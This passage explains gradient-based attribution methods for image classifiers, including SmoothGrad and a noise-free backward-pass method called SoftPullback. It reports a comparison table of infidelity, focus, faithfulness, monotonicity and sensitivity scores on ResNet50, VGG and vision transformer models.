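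*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* applies nearly the same formula without noise. Its method, SoftPullback, leaves the network's predictions unchanged. In the backward pass, it replaces each ReLU's on-off switch with Φ(z/0.6) and softens max-pooling in a similar way. Assuming that the inputs to different units vary independently, the paper justifies these changes as an approximate local average, so a single backward pass does roughly what SmoothGrad does with many.

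The paper compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. In addition to infidelity and max-sensitivity, the table gives three measures for which higher is better. Focus is the extent to which a map of a mosaic highlights the images of the right class. Faithfulness correlation compares attributions with the effect of replacing patches of the image, and monotonicity correlation compares them with how much the output varies under perturbation. The results for a ResNet50 were:

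| | Infidelity | Focus | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity correlation | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 83.3 | 0.634 | 0.241 | 0.275 | 0.952 |
| SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.640 | 0.331 | 0.364 | 0.639 |
| SoftPullback | 6.0 | 0.746 | 0.389 | 0.420 | 0.119 |
| SoftPullback averaged over noisy copies | 8.1 | 0.713 | 0.326 | 0.352 | 0.220 |

SmoothGrad had better average scores than the raw gradient on all five measures, though its gain in Focus is too small to rule out chance. These maps explain the class score before the softmax, which is piecewise linear in a ResNet50, so according to Seo and colleagues' series, SmoothGrad and the raw gradient should be identical. The comparison shows that noise can improve a map even when the higher-order derivatives at the image are zero, although it was not designed to test the conjecture.

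SoftPullback did better than SmoothGrad on every measure, and adding input noise to it worsened its results on all of them. This suggests that on this network, much of the benefit of noise comes from softening the switches, and that further averaging does more harm than good. The size of the drop in infidelity is less informative, because infidelity depends on a map's overall scale as well as its pattern. A variant that moves the image step by step and uses the total displacement as its map had an even lower infidelity, 5.4, although a displacement has no natural scale for predicting changes in the network's score.

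Replacing gradients with the new backward rules improved the result in 46 of 60 comparisons across a ResNet50, a VGG network and a vision transformer, made it worse in seven and had no clear effect in seven. The gains were less consistent on the transformer, with 13 improvements in 20 comparisons, and the independence assumption is also less plausible there. Ordinary SmoothGrad had the best monotonicity correlation on both VGG and the transformer.
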